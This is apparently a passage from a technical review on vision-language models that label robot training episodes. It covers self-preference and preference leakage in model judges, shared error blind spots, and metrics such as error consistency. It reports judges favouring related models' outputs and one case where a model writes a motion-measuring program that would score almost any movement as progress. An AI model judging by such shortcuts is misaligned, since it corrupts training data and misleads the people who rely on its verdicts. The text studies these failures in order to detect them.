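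In the answer-key test by Kim and colleagues, the judge had only the models' chosen options to assess, with no prose to recognise, and it still favoured related models. Shared wrong beliefs can therefore produce favouritism even when style plays no part.

Evidence that models favour their own style comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that the better a language model could recognise its own text, the more it preferred that text. They varied this ability through prompting and fine-tuning to test whether the preference changed with it. Recognition may not be necessary, since other research has found that models give higher scores to text they would have been likely to produce themselves.

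If style matters, removing differences in style should reduce the bias. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a separate model rewrite both sides' answers in the same style. Before this, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave its own answers a win rate 18.7 points higher than a panel of other models did. The rewriting reduced that gap to 7.2 points. Model size also made a big difference, with a gap of 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion.

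Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the third explanation in *Preference Leakage*. They had three large models each write answers to 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The large models then judged the students against each other. The leakage score is the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student. For example, the score would be 20% if each judge gave its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%.

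The score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as the two judges and Mistral-7B as the student. It fell as the model that wrote the training data became less closely related to the judge. The score was about 19% to 22% when that model was a descendant of the judge, 8.9% when the two were different models from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different generations of one company's models. However, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no effect towards their respective students.

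The judges identified their own students' answers correctly only 30% to 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The answers did differ in detectable ways, because a small classifier trained to tell three students apart was 82% accurate. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on questions with one definite answer, such as mathematics. "Did the robot put the red cube on the blue block?" is much closer to that kind of question than to judging an essay.

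When a model judges image captions, it is hard to tell whether it favours a caption for its style or because it interprets the image the same way. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 VLMs caption 4,500 images and score their own and one another's captions. Every model favoured its own captions, even after the scores were adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each captioner was. Four models built on Qwen favoured one another in nine of twelve pairings. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that had inherited parts of its training. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which have no known connection, also strongly favoured each other.

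In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most of the other judges scored the caption lower than they usually scored captions. Gemini gave it full marks, well above its average of 0.76 for its own captions. The high score could reflect a preference for familiar wording, or just as likely, the model could have misread the picture in the same way as both writer and judge. Only the second explanation would apply to a labeler that watches a robot and reads only the instruction.

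### Sometimes the favourite is better

A model that prefers its own answers may simply have written better ones. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. On mathematics problems where exactly one of two answers was correct, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time.

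When Qwen2.5-72B's own answer to a mathematics problem was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. On factual questions, it did so 73% of the time. Stronger models made fewer errors but tended to be worse at rejecting the errors they did make. A loop builder who looks only at a labeler's overall accuracy could easily miss this problem, because these cases are a small part of the total.

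Even so, a judge that picks its own wrong answer may not be favouring itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that judges often vote badly on questions they can't answer, whoever wrote the answers. To test this, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured the difference:

$$\Delta = P(\text{judge prefers its own answer to } r) - P(\text{judge prefers the stand-in to } r).$$

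Here $r$ is the better answer that the model's own answer and the stand-in each compete against. If authorship matters, $\Delta$ should be positive. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own worse answers 33.5% of its vote on average but gave the stand-ins 7.6 points more, so the 33.5% is not evidence of self-preference. For Gemma-2-9B, on a test of general helpfulness, a gap of 22.9 points remained out of an original 43.5. In reproductions of four earlier studies, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

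This is a good reason to doubt that judges favour their own answers simply because they are their own, but it does little to reduce the risk in robot labeling. A labeler can approve a policy's failures without favouring the policy if both are unreliable in the same scenes. The stand-in test may even remove some of this effect. If the stand-in contains the same wrong answer as the judge's own, the judge will accept both, and $\Delta$ will be close to zero. This probably happens a lot, since models often give the same wrong answers.

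### Which of these effects can reach robot data

A labeler that sees only the instruction and a camera recording has no text in which to recognise a related model's style. Most of the literature on self-preference therefore has no obvious bearing on whether a VLM will accept the wrong cube as correct. Generated video is a less clear case, since a model makes the pixels.

That changes when the labeler reads text written by a related model, such as a plan the policy might print before it moves or another model's caption summarising the video. If the caption reports that the robot stacked the red cube, the labeler may judge the sentence and pay little attention to the frames. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links VLM judges' heavy reliance on language to a tendency to overvalue informative answers, and a detailed plan or caption is informative. An easy check is to run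 the labeler on the same episodes with and without the text. If many verdicts change from failure to success when the text is present, the labeler shouldn't receive it.

The instruction itself can be wrong. In the loop that Zhou and colleagues ran, one VLM both proposed the tasks and judged the results. Suppose the VLM mistakes an eggplant for a grape and proposes "put the grape in the bowl". The robot picks up the eggplant because it is the closest match on the table. The VLM then accepts the result because it makes the same mistake again, not because of style, and the policy gains a training example in which an eggplant is called a grape. The policy need not share the mistake at first, but retraining on this example could teach the policy to make it too.

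In the leakage experiments, the students picked up habits by copying text that a judge or its relative had written, whereas in filtered imitation the labeler only selects examples. Li and colleagues ran one experiment closer to filtered imitation, in which the large models chose between pairs of training answers instead of writing them. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%, so selection seems to pass on much less of a judge's preferences than copying does. However, a robot loop may repeat the selection many times, and a false acceptance passes on a wrong action, which is worse than passing on a turn of phrase.

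Shared training data could also lead a labeler to favour motions in a familiar style. In the PaLI loop, the policy and the labeler learned from the same demonstrations. The labeler might then predict faster progress for a motion that resembles those demonstrations than for an unusual one that works equally well. This is speculation, and the language experiments don't test it. Any such bias would depend more on the shared demonstrations than on the shared backbone.

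Shared wrong beliefs lead most directly to the labeler accepting the policy's mistakes. In the red cube example, the labeler accepts the wrong cube just as the judges in the answer-key test accepted wrong answers that matched their own. This can happen without either model recognising the other's writing. The evidence for this overlap is also the strongest of the three, since it appears in hundreds of language models and in VLMs answering questions about photos.

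The size of the effect is harder to carry over to robots. On a table with only two cubes, a policy and a labeler that both pick the wrong cube must pick the same one, so the 42% and 60% from the exams have no equivalent there. The relevant measure is how often the two models are wrong in the same scenes. Bugaud's correlations are a better guide to that, but they come only from models answering questions. Slipped grasps and other failures that don't come from misreading the scene should lower the correlation, while fine-tuning could raise or lower it.

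## What vision-language judges miss in robot tasks, and whether policies miss it too

How well a model answers questions about photos only roughly predicts how well it will label robot data. Judging whether a peg is fully in its hole, or whether a gripper has closed on anything, can depend on a few dozen pixels in a picture of the whole table.

### Movement is easier to judge than contact

Navasardyan and colleagues built FailBench from 2,197 recorded attempts, 1,176 of them failures, drawn from 12 public sources with real robots and two with simulated ones. Three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, and people created the rest by staging mistakes or altering recordings or their labels. The team tested 13 detectors (labelers that output only success or failure), giving each one the instruction and the recording. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average balanced accuracy, 0.77.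 Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, reached 0.75, and the weakest detector scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

The averages combine sources with very different scores. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scored 0.90 on one source and 0.60 on another. The hardest recordings show a robot fitting parts into an assembly board, where success depends on contact between small pieces. No detector scored above 0.60 on these, and the average was 0.52.

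Navasardyan and colleagues also inspected some of the errors by hand. The detectors mostly caught robots that handled the wrong object or one of the wrong colour, and mostly missed slipped grasps, bad placements and grippers that closed on nothing. If this holds generally, labelers would be best at catching failures like the one in the red cube example, which are the most likely to come from a shared misreading. But the inspection followed no fixed protocol, covered a small share of the errors and mostly concerned Gemma-4-31B.

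In one of the 14 sources, half of the failures involve the wrong object and half a wrong placement or state. The detectors averaged only 0.61 on this source, which is a reason for caution. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.79 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.63. The published scores don't separate the two kinds of failure, so the wrong-object cases may have been easier to detect. The detectors also saw only the first and last frames.

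Newer models do very well in some settings. Chen tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found a balanced accuracy of 93.3% on 268 recordings of one type of low-cost arm, but 77.8% on 459 recordings from other labs and robots. It received only four frames per attempt, so it might do better with more. It also correctly judged 92.6% of 135 videos that robot owners had shared online, but the person who labeled those videos had first excluded another 65 with unclear outcomes. A training loop can't always exclude such episodes, so its labeler sometimes has to guess.

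### When in doubt, "success"

Navasardyan and colleagues report that models tend to answer "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. This observation comes from the same informal inspection, so they give no figure for how strong the tendency is. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, which stayed empty. Gemma-4-31B answered "success" and, in a verification step in its written reasoning, described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. In another recording, some grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other views showed them on the table. The model received all three views and again answered "success".

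FailBench contains one rough measure of false acceptance. One of its sources consists of 30 kitchen recordings that all end in failure, so every "success" label is wrong. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 40% of the failures (57% in a rerun with different settings), GPT-4o 53% and Gemma-4-31B 73%. RoboReward-8B, the larger of the two labelers that Lee and colleagues trained, recognised none. The figures don't give a general rate of false acceptance, because there were only 30 episodes and they followed a script on a real robot.

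Reasoning for longer may not prevent these errors. Gemma-4-31B already wrote more when it was wrong (1,868 characters on average) than when it was right (1,464). Difficult recordings probably lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so this difference doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, but it does show that the model wasn't simply cutting its reasoning short on difficult cases. Extra text also adds no new evidence about the scene, and if the model starts by assuming that the robot succeeded, it can use the extra reasoning to justify that assumption.

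Lee and colleagues asked Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, to rate robots' attempts from 1 to 5, and found similar mistakes. The model gave a 5 to a robot that was told to pull out a drawer but slid off to one side of the handle and left the drawer closed. It also gave a 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel, even though the monkey was still hanging above the towel in the last frame.

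When Lee and colleagues asked for a detailed description of the closed-drawer video, the model identified the objects correctly but described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. It seems to have filled in what normally happens next. However, the same model gave a score of only 2 to a robot that did open the drawer, and its description ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. So a tendency to report success doesn't explain all of the model's errors, because it also misses the moment that decides the outcome.

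Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *D&A* that the instruction encourages the model to assume success. They gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the robot's progress at "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a short program that measured how much the picture changed from frame to frame, so almost any movement would raise the score.

Their remedy is to have the VLM describe the video without seeing the instruction, and then use a separate call to compare the description with the instruction. They tested this by having models rank good, mediocre and failed attempts, where a score of 1 means a perfect ranking. The full method, which included a list of the objects in the scene, raised the score from 0.486 to 0.626. Without that list the score was only 0.457, because the descriptions left out objects that mattered. This supports the idea that knowing the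 instruction biases the verdict, but a labeler can also know too little about the task to describe the video well.

In one robot experiment, the instruction was "put the fruit in the bowl", but the policy kept picking up an ice cream cone instead of the banana. TOPReward, a labeling method that uses the probability a VLM assigns to the word "True", gave high scores to attempts with either object. The policy was π0, which is built on PaliGemma, while TOPReward ran on a Qwen model. The two had no known backbone in common, and TOPReward may have accepted the cone because it scored nearly everything highly, so this isn't clear evidence of a shared misreading. In the training data, though, the high scores for the cone would do the same damage as a shared misreading.

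### Rewording the instruction can change the verdict

A labeler's score can also depend on the wording of the task. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) wrote 21,673 paraphrases of the instructions for 2,390 real-robot recordings. Three language models checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. Labelers then scored every recording from 1 to 5 under each wording. In one example, the wordings were "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl", and the same recording scored 1 under one and 5 under the other.

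Jeung and colleagues counted how often a recording received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) under different wordings of the task. This happened most often with paraphrases that turned an action into a description of the final state, or the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory scores to 60.7% of recordings under these paraphrases, GPT-5.1 to 30.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 16.4%. A recording counts if even one of several paraphrases produces a contradiction, so a single rewording is less likely to cause one than these figures suggest. For GPT-5.1, about 10% of individual paraphrases reversed the verdict given for the original wording.

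Neither larger size nor explicit reasoning reliably made the models more consistent. Qwen3-VL contradicted itself on 25.7% of recordings with 8 billion parameters, 19.3% with 32 billion and 25.7% with 235 billion. Turning on reasoning made GPT-5.1 more consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less so. Training on robot recordings seems to help more. RoboReward-8B contradicted itself on 11.4% of recordings, although these came from RoboReward's own benchmark and so were similar to its training data.

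A single wrong verdict is therefore weak evidence of a blind spot. If a labeler accepts the near-red cube as "the red cube" but rejects it as "the cube that is red", the problem may be the wording rather than how the model distinguishes colours. Running each disputed episode through the labeler with several phrasings would help distinguish the two causes.

### Do labelers fail on the same episodes?

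Navasardyan and colleagues compared the errors of every pair of detectors. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the sets of attempts that two detectors got wrong, their overlap is

$$\frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|},$$

the number that both got wrong divided by the number that at least one got wrong. Identical errors give 1 and completely separate errors give 0. If two detectors make ten errors each and five are the same, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33.

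The average over all 78 pairs of detectors was 0.28, which seems low. Excluding two detectors that almost always answer "failure", only 59 of the 2,197 attempts were misjudged by all of the other eleven. Even so, a majority vote of the three best detectors scored only 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone.

An overlap of 0.28 is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. If two detectors have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and their errors are independent, the expected overlap is

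$$\frac{e_1e_2}{e_1+e_2-e_1e_2}.$$

The last column of this table applies the formula to FailBench's pooled results. It is approximate, because it treats balanced accuracy as ordinary accuracy.

| Pair of detectors | Relation | Measured overlap | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B | Same family | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o | Different companies | 0.34 | 0.19 |
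| Qwen3-VL-8B and RoboReward-8B | Same family | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B | Bases from two Qwen generations | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B and RoboFAC-7B | Two Qwen generations | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The two Qwen3-VL models' errors overlap about twice as much as they would if they were independent. But the errors of Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o, which have no known relationship, overlap almost as much. This fits the studies of exam questions and photos, in which most of the agreement also appeared between unrelated models.

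The figure for RoboReward-8B, 0.19, is more surprising. Lee and colleagues made the model by fine-tuning a Qwen3-VL-8B model, yet its errors overlap with those of Qwen3-VL-8B no more than chance would predict. However, they fine-tuned the "Instruct" version, while the overlap table uses the "Thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning first. The 0.19 is therefore the overlap between two closely related models, not between a fine-tuned model and the one it was made from.

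How much two detectors' errors overlap seems to depend partly on which answer each detector favours. RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B almost always answer "failure", so nearly all their errors are rejected successes. Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the overlap of 0.82 between the two models' errors to this shared bias, not to shared perception. RoboReward-8B's errors also overlap strongly with those of both models, at 0.54 and 0.59, so most of them must be rejected successes too. Qwen3-VL-2B's errors are almost entirely separate from RoboFAC-7B's, which suggests that Qwen3-VL-2B accepts nearly everything.

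A tendency to give one answer can therefore exaggerate or hide how often two models misread the same scenes. If two labelers both confuse orange-red with red, but one rejects any attempt that isn't perfectly clear, their errors will overlap little. RoboReward-8B kept its Qwen parent's vision encoder unchanged, so a low overlap doesn't rule out an inherited weakness in the encoder.

Fine-tuning a labeler doesn't always make it more accurate. Navasardyan and colleagues compared five specialised detectors with the exact models they were fine-tuned from, and none of the detectors scored higher on average. RoboReward-8B scored 0.62 and its base model 0.68, although fine-tuning had clearly improved the model on RoboReward's own benchmark. In Chen's results, fine-tuning raised RoboJev's balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2% on the type of arm in its training data, but on other labs' robots the fine-tuned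 model scored 78.2%, slightly below its base model's 79.4%.

Lee and colleagues' benchmark provides another hint that related models share weak spots. It reports the average error of 22 models on each data source, again on a scale from 1 to 5. On one set of recordings from Berkeley, five of the six Gemini models were off by 1.25 to 1.39 points, while GPT-5 was off by 0.85 and GPT-5 mini by 0.41. On a different Berkeley set, three of those five Gemini models were the most accurate of all 22. Averages can't establish that the models failed on the same episodes, but overall ability doesn't easily explain the pattern.

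Two models can agree on a label that is wrong. Chen trained RoboJev partly on labels that GPT-6 Astra and another OpenAI model agreed on with high confidence, and warns that errors both models make could have passed this filter.

### What a policy keeps from its backbone

The evidence so far only compares labelers with each other. Whether a policy shares a labeler's blind spots also depends on how much robot training changes the policy's backbone.

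*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned nine VLMs into policies by the same simple method, adding less than 1% new parameters, and tested them in three simulators. In one simulator, VLMs that were better at answering questions about images also made better policies, but there was no apparent relationship in the other two. The smallest VLM, Kosmos-2, had the highest success rate in one of those two, at 60.4%. The team also fine-tuned VLMs on robot-related questions, such as pointing to a location or estimating distances, before turning them into policies. This improved the VLMs' answers to those questions but not the policies' performance on the tasks.

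*VLANeXt Family* (2026) did find that stronger VLMs generally gave stronger policies when it compared several backbones in one design. It suggests that the difference may arise because its larger policy module can make better use of a strong backbone than a lightweight module can. Zhang and colleagues also found that policies trained without any pretrained VLM failed badly in two of the simulators. So policies clearly keep something useful from the backbone, but average success rates can't show whether they also keep its specific mistakes.

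Freezing parts of a vision-language model during policy training gives a better idea of what changes. When Zhang and colleagues froze the vision encoder while training a policy from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, its success rate in one simulator fell from 48.0% to 24.0%. With PaliGemma, it fell from 55.3% to 13.3%. Freezing the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word at the model's input, made little difference.

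To test whether the encoder only has to get used to simulated pictures, the team first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot actions from real photographs, then built a policy from it with the encoder frozen. The policy succeeded 45.7% of the time when the encoder had been trained in the first stage, and 28.0% when it had been frozen in that stage too, about the same as with no first stage. The team concludes that controlling a robot requires visual details that answering questions doesn't.

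A good policy's vision encoder will therefore often differ from that of a labeler built from the same model. But an encoder can learn to represent a gripper's exact position and still confuse red with orange-red. Developers also sometimes keep the encoder frozen, as in the PaLI loop.

*Mantis* (2025) notes that robot training can also damage the backbone, often overwriting the links between images and text that the VLM learned in pretraining. Xu and colleagues connect this damage with the tendency to ignore instructions. As the action expert, which starts with random weights, learns to ignore instructions, the training signal it passes back harms the backbone's language representations. A policy damaged this way might confuse objects that the original VLM can tell apart, and a labeler built from that VLM would then have a good chance of catching the mistake.

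In other cases, the policy may barely use the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy built on Qwen3-VL-4B that never received any instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the normal version. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the image was usually enough to work out the task.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) explains this sort of behaviour with Bayes' rule. For an action $a$, an image $o$ and an instruction $l$,

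$$P(a \mid o,l) \propto P(a \mid o)\,P(l \mid a,o).$$

The first factor is what the robot usually does in such a scene, and the second is how well the action fits the instruction. If the first is strong enough, the robot does what it usually does regardless of the instruction. This habit comes from the robot data, not the backbone, so we shouldn't expect a labeler that never trained on that data to share it.

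*Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (Kurihara and Sunamoto, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of a policy with its backbone. Kurihara and Sunamoto tested GR00T N1.7 on simulated tasks in which the instruction identifies a bowl by a nearby landmark, such as "the bowl on the stove" or "the bowl on the wooden cabinet", and replaced the landmark's name with synonyms that weren't in the training instructions. They also asked Cosmos-Reason2-2B, the VLM from which the policy's VLM was derived, which of two bowls each instruction meant, and it favoured the right one in 199 of 200 cases.

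In the stove and cabinet tasks, the policy approached the right bowl in 460 of 500 attempts when the instructions used synonyms. It did so in only 4 of 300 when made-up words replaced the landmark's name, so it was clearly using the meaning of the synonyms. Yet it completed the cabinet task in only 67.6% of attempts with synonyms, compared with all 50 attempts with the original wording. It never approached the other bowl in the 81 failed attempts, and it reached the right one in 54 of them.

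A third task used a bowl next to a ramekin, a small baking dish. The policy succeeded in 12.8% of attempts with synonyms for "ramekin" and in 70.9% with made-up words. Its parent VLM made only one error across all the tasks when given the same synonyms. A labeler built from that VLM would probably identify the correct bowl, so it wouldn't share this problem.

This is good evidence that a policy can fail where its backbone is right. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when the backbone is wrong, because the backbone was wrong only once in 200. The study also covers one policy and a handful of tasks, and the VLM's task was to identify a bowl, not to judge whether an attempt had succeeded.

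Policies with different backbones can also fail in similar ways. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) compared π0.5 with OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA from a different model family. Both had trained on the same 40 simulated tasks, and the team tested them on 90 new ones. One annotator then sorted the instructions each policy had failed on.

| Main cause of failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
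|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood a spatial reference | 47% | 50% |
| Took the wrong object | 25% | 22% |
| Right target, but moved too far or not far enough | 23% | 22% |
| Gave up after the first step | 5% | 7% |

In a typical misunderstanding, two policies were asked for the middle bowl in a row of identical bowls. Despite their different backbones, both took the bowl nearest the middle of the image, not the middle of the row. They may have learned this from the robot data they had in common, or the tasks may be confusing. Kwon and colleagues didn't test whether a VLM labeler also interprets "middle" by position in the image. A labeler that does, even one from a third model family, will accept the wrong bowl.

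No published study seems to have used a policy's own backbone to judge whether the policy's failed episodes succeeded, so the evidence supports only a general expectation. The labeler is more likely to have a matching weakness when a failure comes from vision or spatial language than when it comes from motor errors or habits in the robot data. A match is more likely still if the developers froze the parts of the backbone that handle vision and spatial language.

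## Measuring the overlap between labeler errors and policy failures

Published work doesn't establish how often a robot policy and its labeler misread the same scenes, so anyone building a training loop has to measure this for their own loop. The procedure below is a proposal that combines methods from research on image classifiers, language models and robot judges. The best time to run it is before the labeler's labels start to influence the policy.

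1. Collect episodes whose real outcome is known, including many failures of the policy in question.
2. Record the cause of each failure.
3. Calculate how often the labeler accepts failures from each cause, as well as overall.
4. Ask the policy's backbone the labeler's question about the same episodes, and compare the two models' errors.
5. Repeat all this with a second policy and a second labeler, both from another model family.

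### The failures have to come from the current policy

A labeler can pass a test on one set of failures and then miss the ones the policy actually produces. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm place a cube in a tray while Qwen3.8-27B judged the final image from a low front camera. The labeler accepted none of the failures in a fixed test set. During later training, the robot sometimes ended an attempt still holding the cube just below the tray's rim, which hid the gap under the cube. The test set had only included cubes held above the rim. When the team created both kinds of failure in the same 40 scenes, the labeler accepted 0 of 160 failures above the rim and 148 of 160 below it.

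The mix of failures also changes as a policy improves. In a separate run, Guan and colleagues trained the policy only on attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, so the labeler had no influence on it. Compared with the untrained policy, the success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%, and the share of attempts that ended with the cube still held in the air fell from 15.9% to 1.8%. But the labeler accepted 50.0% of the remaining failures, up from 31.1%, because a larger share of them were below the rim. The policy was a scripted controller with a few adjustable numbers, and about half of the increase in the labeler's acceptance rate also appeared when the team refitted those numbers to all attempts, successful or not. A policy built on a VLM may change in other ways, but this result is still a good reason to repeat the test with each new version.

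These results also show why a false acceptance rate needs a clear denominator. If $b$ is the share of attempts that end in a given kind of failure and $c$ is the share of those failures that the labeler accepts, then

$$m = b\,c$$

is the share of all attempts that end in an accepted failure. In the tray experiment, $m$ fell from 5.0% to 0.9% while $c$ rose. Someone who wants to know how much bad data enters training needs $m$, and someone who wants to know whether the labeler can detect the remaining failures needs $c$.

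Collecting failures takes longer when the policy is good. The trained tray policy produced only 175 of these held-cube failures in 10,000 attempts. Harder starting scenes or an earlier version of the policy will produce more failures, but they may be of a different kind, so it helps to record which starting scene and policy version produced each one.

### Sorting failures by cause

An overall false acceptance rate can hide a serious blind spot. Suppose a policy fails 200 times, with 150 slipped grasps and 50 wrong-object failures. If the labeler accepts 12 of the slips and 28 of the wrong-object failures, its overall rate is 20%, but it has accepted more than half of the wrong-object failures. Guan and colleagues found a milder version of this. Qwen3.8-27B accepted about 10% of failures in their tests, roughly half as many as a smaller Qwen model. But in another pool of attempts, 62% of the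 failures it accepted showed cubes held in the air and seen from one oblique camera, compared with 28% for the smaller model.

A simulator can sort failures by where objects ended up. For example, one rule in the tray experiment grouped all cubes that the gripper still held more than 6 mm above the surface, although the labeler treated cubes above the rim very differently from those below it. The underlying measurements, such as height and how much of the object the camera could see, are therefore worth saving so that the categories can be split later.

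The simulator usually doesn't show why the policy acted as it did, so a person has to watch the recordings. Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, sorted 200 attempts by each of several policies into success and four kinds of failure. The robot had to pick up an object in a cluttered room. They found that going for the wrong object accounted for almost all of the drop in success as clutter increased. For a shared-error test, the categories should at least separate wrong objects, wrong places, stopping early, slips and outcomes the camera can't show. Where the cause of a wrong-object failure is unclear, repainting or moving the distractor can help identify it, as in the red cube example.

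Whoever records the causes shouldn't see the labeler's verdicts, because they may then look harder for a visual explanation when the labeler accepted a failure. They will probably also have to write their own categories, since Navasardyan and colleagues found that their 14 public data sources had no common set of failure types.

### Asking the backbone the labeler's question

A policy outputs movements, so it cannot answer the labeler's yes-or-no question, but the version of its backbone from before robot training can. Both models should receive the same frames and instruction. If the backbone accepts only still images, the labeler should use the same images for this test.

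The backbone may be too weak for the comparison to mean much. *I-FailSense* (2025) describes a failure detector built from PaliGemma2, a VLM from the same series as the backbone of π0.5. Before any fine-tuning, PaliGemma2 performed close to chance at recognising when a robot's behaviour didn't match the instruction. Errors made at near-chance accuracy are mostly noise, so low overlap with them is weak evidence about the labeler.

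The backbone's answer also only approximates what the policy perceives. *SAFE* (2025) shows that a small detector can learn to tell from the internal features of several VLAs whether an attempt is succeeding or failing. So a policy's features may indicate a failure that its backbone would label a success. The backbone may also recognize a failure that the policy's features don't reflect, since robot training can damage what the backbone knew. The comparison therefore still needs the recorded cause of each failure. If the backbone and the labeler both mark an episode as a success when the gripper simply slipped, they have made the same error, but that error doesn't explain the policy's failure.

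### Scoring the overlap

One measure of how much two models' errors coincide is raw agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, the share of the episodes judged by both models on which both are right or both are wrong. Two models whose errors are independent and that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of episodes, so a high value may only mean that both are accurate.

Navasardyan and colleagues reported overlap as intersection over union, the number of episodes both models missed divided by the number at least one missed. This measure doesn't correct for chance. Two models whose errors are independent would score $0.09/0.51$, or about 0.18, if each erred 30% of the time, and about 0.05 if each erred 10% of the time.

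Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to deal with this. If the two models have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, independent errors would produce an agreement of

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most there could be:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

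A value of 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same episodes, 0 is the value expected if their errors were independent, and a negative value means they tend to err on different episodes.

Here is an invented example with 100 episodes. The labeler errs on 20, the backbone on 25, and both on 12.

| | Backbone right | Backbone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler right | 67 | 13 |
| Labeler wrong | 8 | 12 |

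If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on only 5 episodes, since $0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.05$. The observed agreement is $0.67 + 0.12 = 0.79$, and the expected agreement is $0.80 \times 0.75 + 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.65$. This gives

$$k = \frac{0.79 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} = 0.40.$$

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two models are equally accurate, $k$ is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent, to produce the observed overlap. In this example the accuracies differ slightly, so a $k$ of 0.40 corresponds to copying 37% or 44% of results, depending on which model copies. Copying is only a way to picture the number, because a third factor, such as a poorly placed camera, can produce the same overlap.

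Goel and colleagues extended error consistency to use the probabilities that models assign to their answers. They call the result CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. For a yes-or-no question, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the two models give to "success" in an episode. The observed agreement is then the average over all episodes of

$$p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

CAPA's expected agreement has the same form as before, but uses the average probability each model gave to the correct answer instead of its accuracy. If one model gives "success" a probability of 51% and the other gives it 49%, error consistency counts a full disagreement, while CAPA counts an agreement of about 0.5. When the models give only yes-or-no verdicts, CAPA and error consistency are identical, so both are 0.40 in the example.

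| Measure | Value in the example | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.79 | Two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated |
| Intersection over union | 0.36 (0.125 if independent) | The level expected by chance, which depends on both error rates |
| Error consistency | 0.40 | How confident the models were; its maximum is below 1 when their accuracies differ (0.86 here) |
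| CAPA | 0.40 without probabilities | Overlap between unsure models: two identical models that always give the correct answer 60% score 0 |

If two models both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they must have given the same answer. The same-wrong-answer rate that Kim and colleagues used is therefore useful only if both models also answer a more specific question, such as "Which object did the robot put on the blue block?" If both name the red cube when the robot stacked the orange-red one, that is much better evidence of a shared misreading than two matching "success" labels.

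A shared bias towards one label can inflate all these measures, as it did for the two FailBench detectors that almost always output "failure". If both models label every episode "success" in a set with equal numbers of successes and failures, $k$ is 1. Calculating the overlap on failures alone avoids this, although $k$ is then undefined if both models label every failure "success".

Mixing different kinds of failure creates a similar problem. Suppose half the failures are visible to the camera and each model accepts 10% of them, while the other half are hidden from it and each model accepts 90%. Even if the models' errors are independent within each half, $k$ over all the failures is 0.64. The overlap therefore has to be calculated separately for each cause of failure, ideally for scenes of similar difficulty.

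Estimating $k$ precisely takes a lot of data. Klein and colleagues calculated that with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval for $k$ is still about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per model and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. With few trials and a very accurate model, the estimate of $k$ tends to be too low, and if exactly one of the two models makes no errors, it is always 0. A good labeler can therefore appear independent of the backbone because the test contained too few of its errors.

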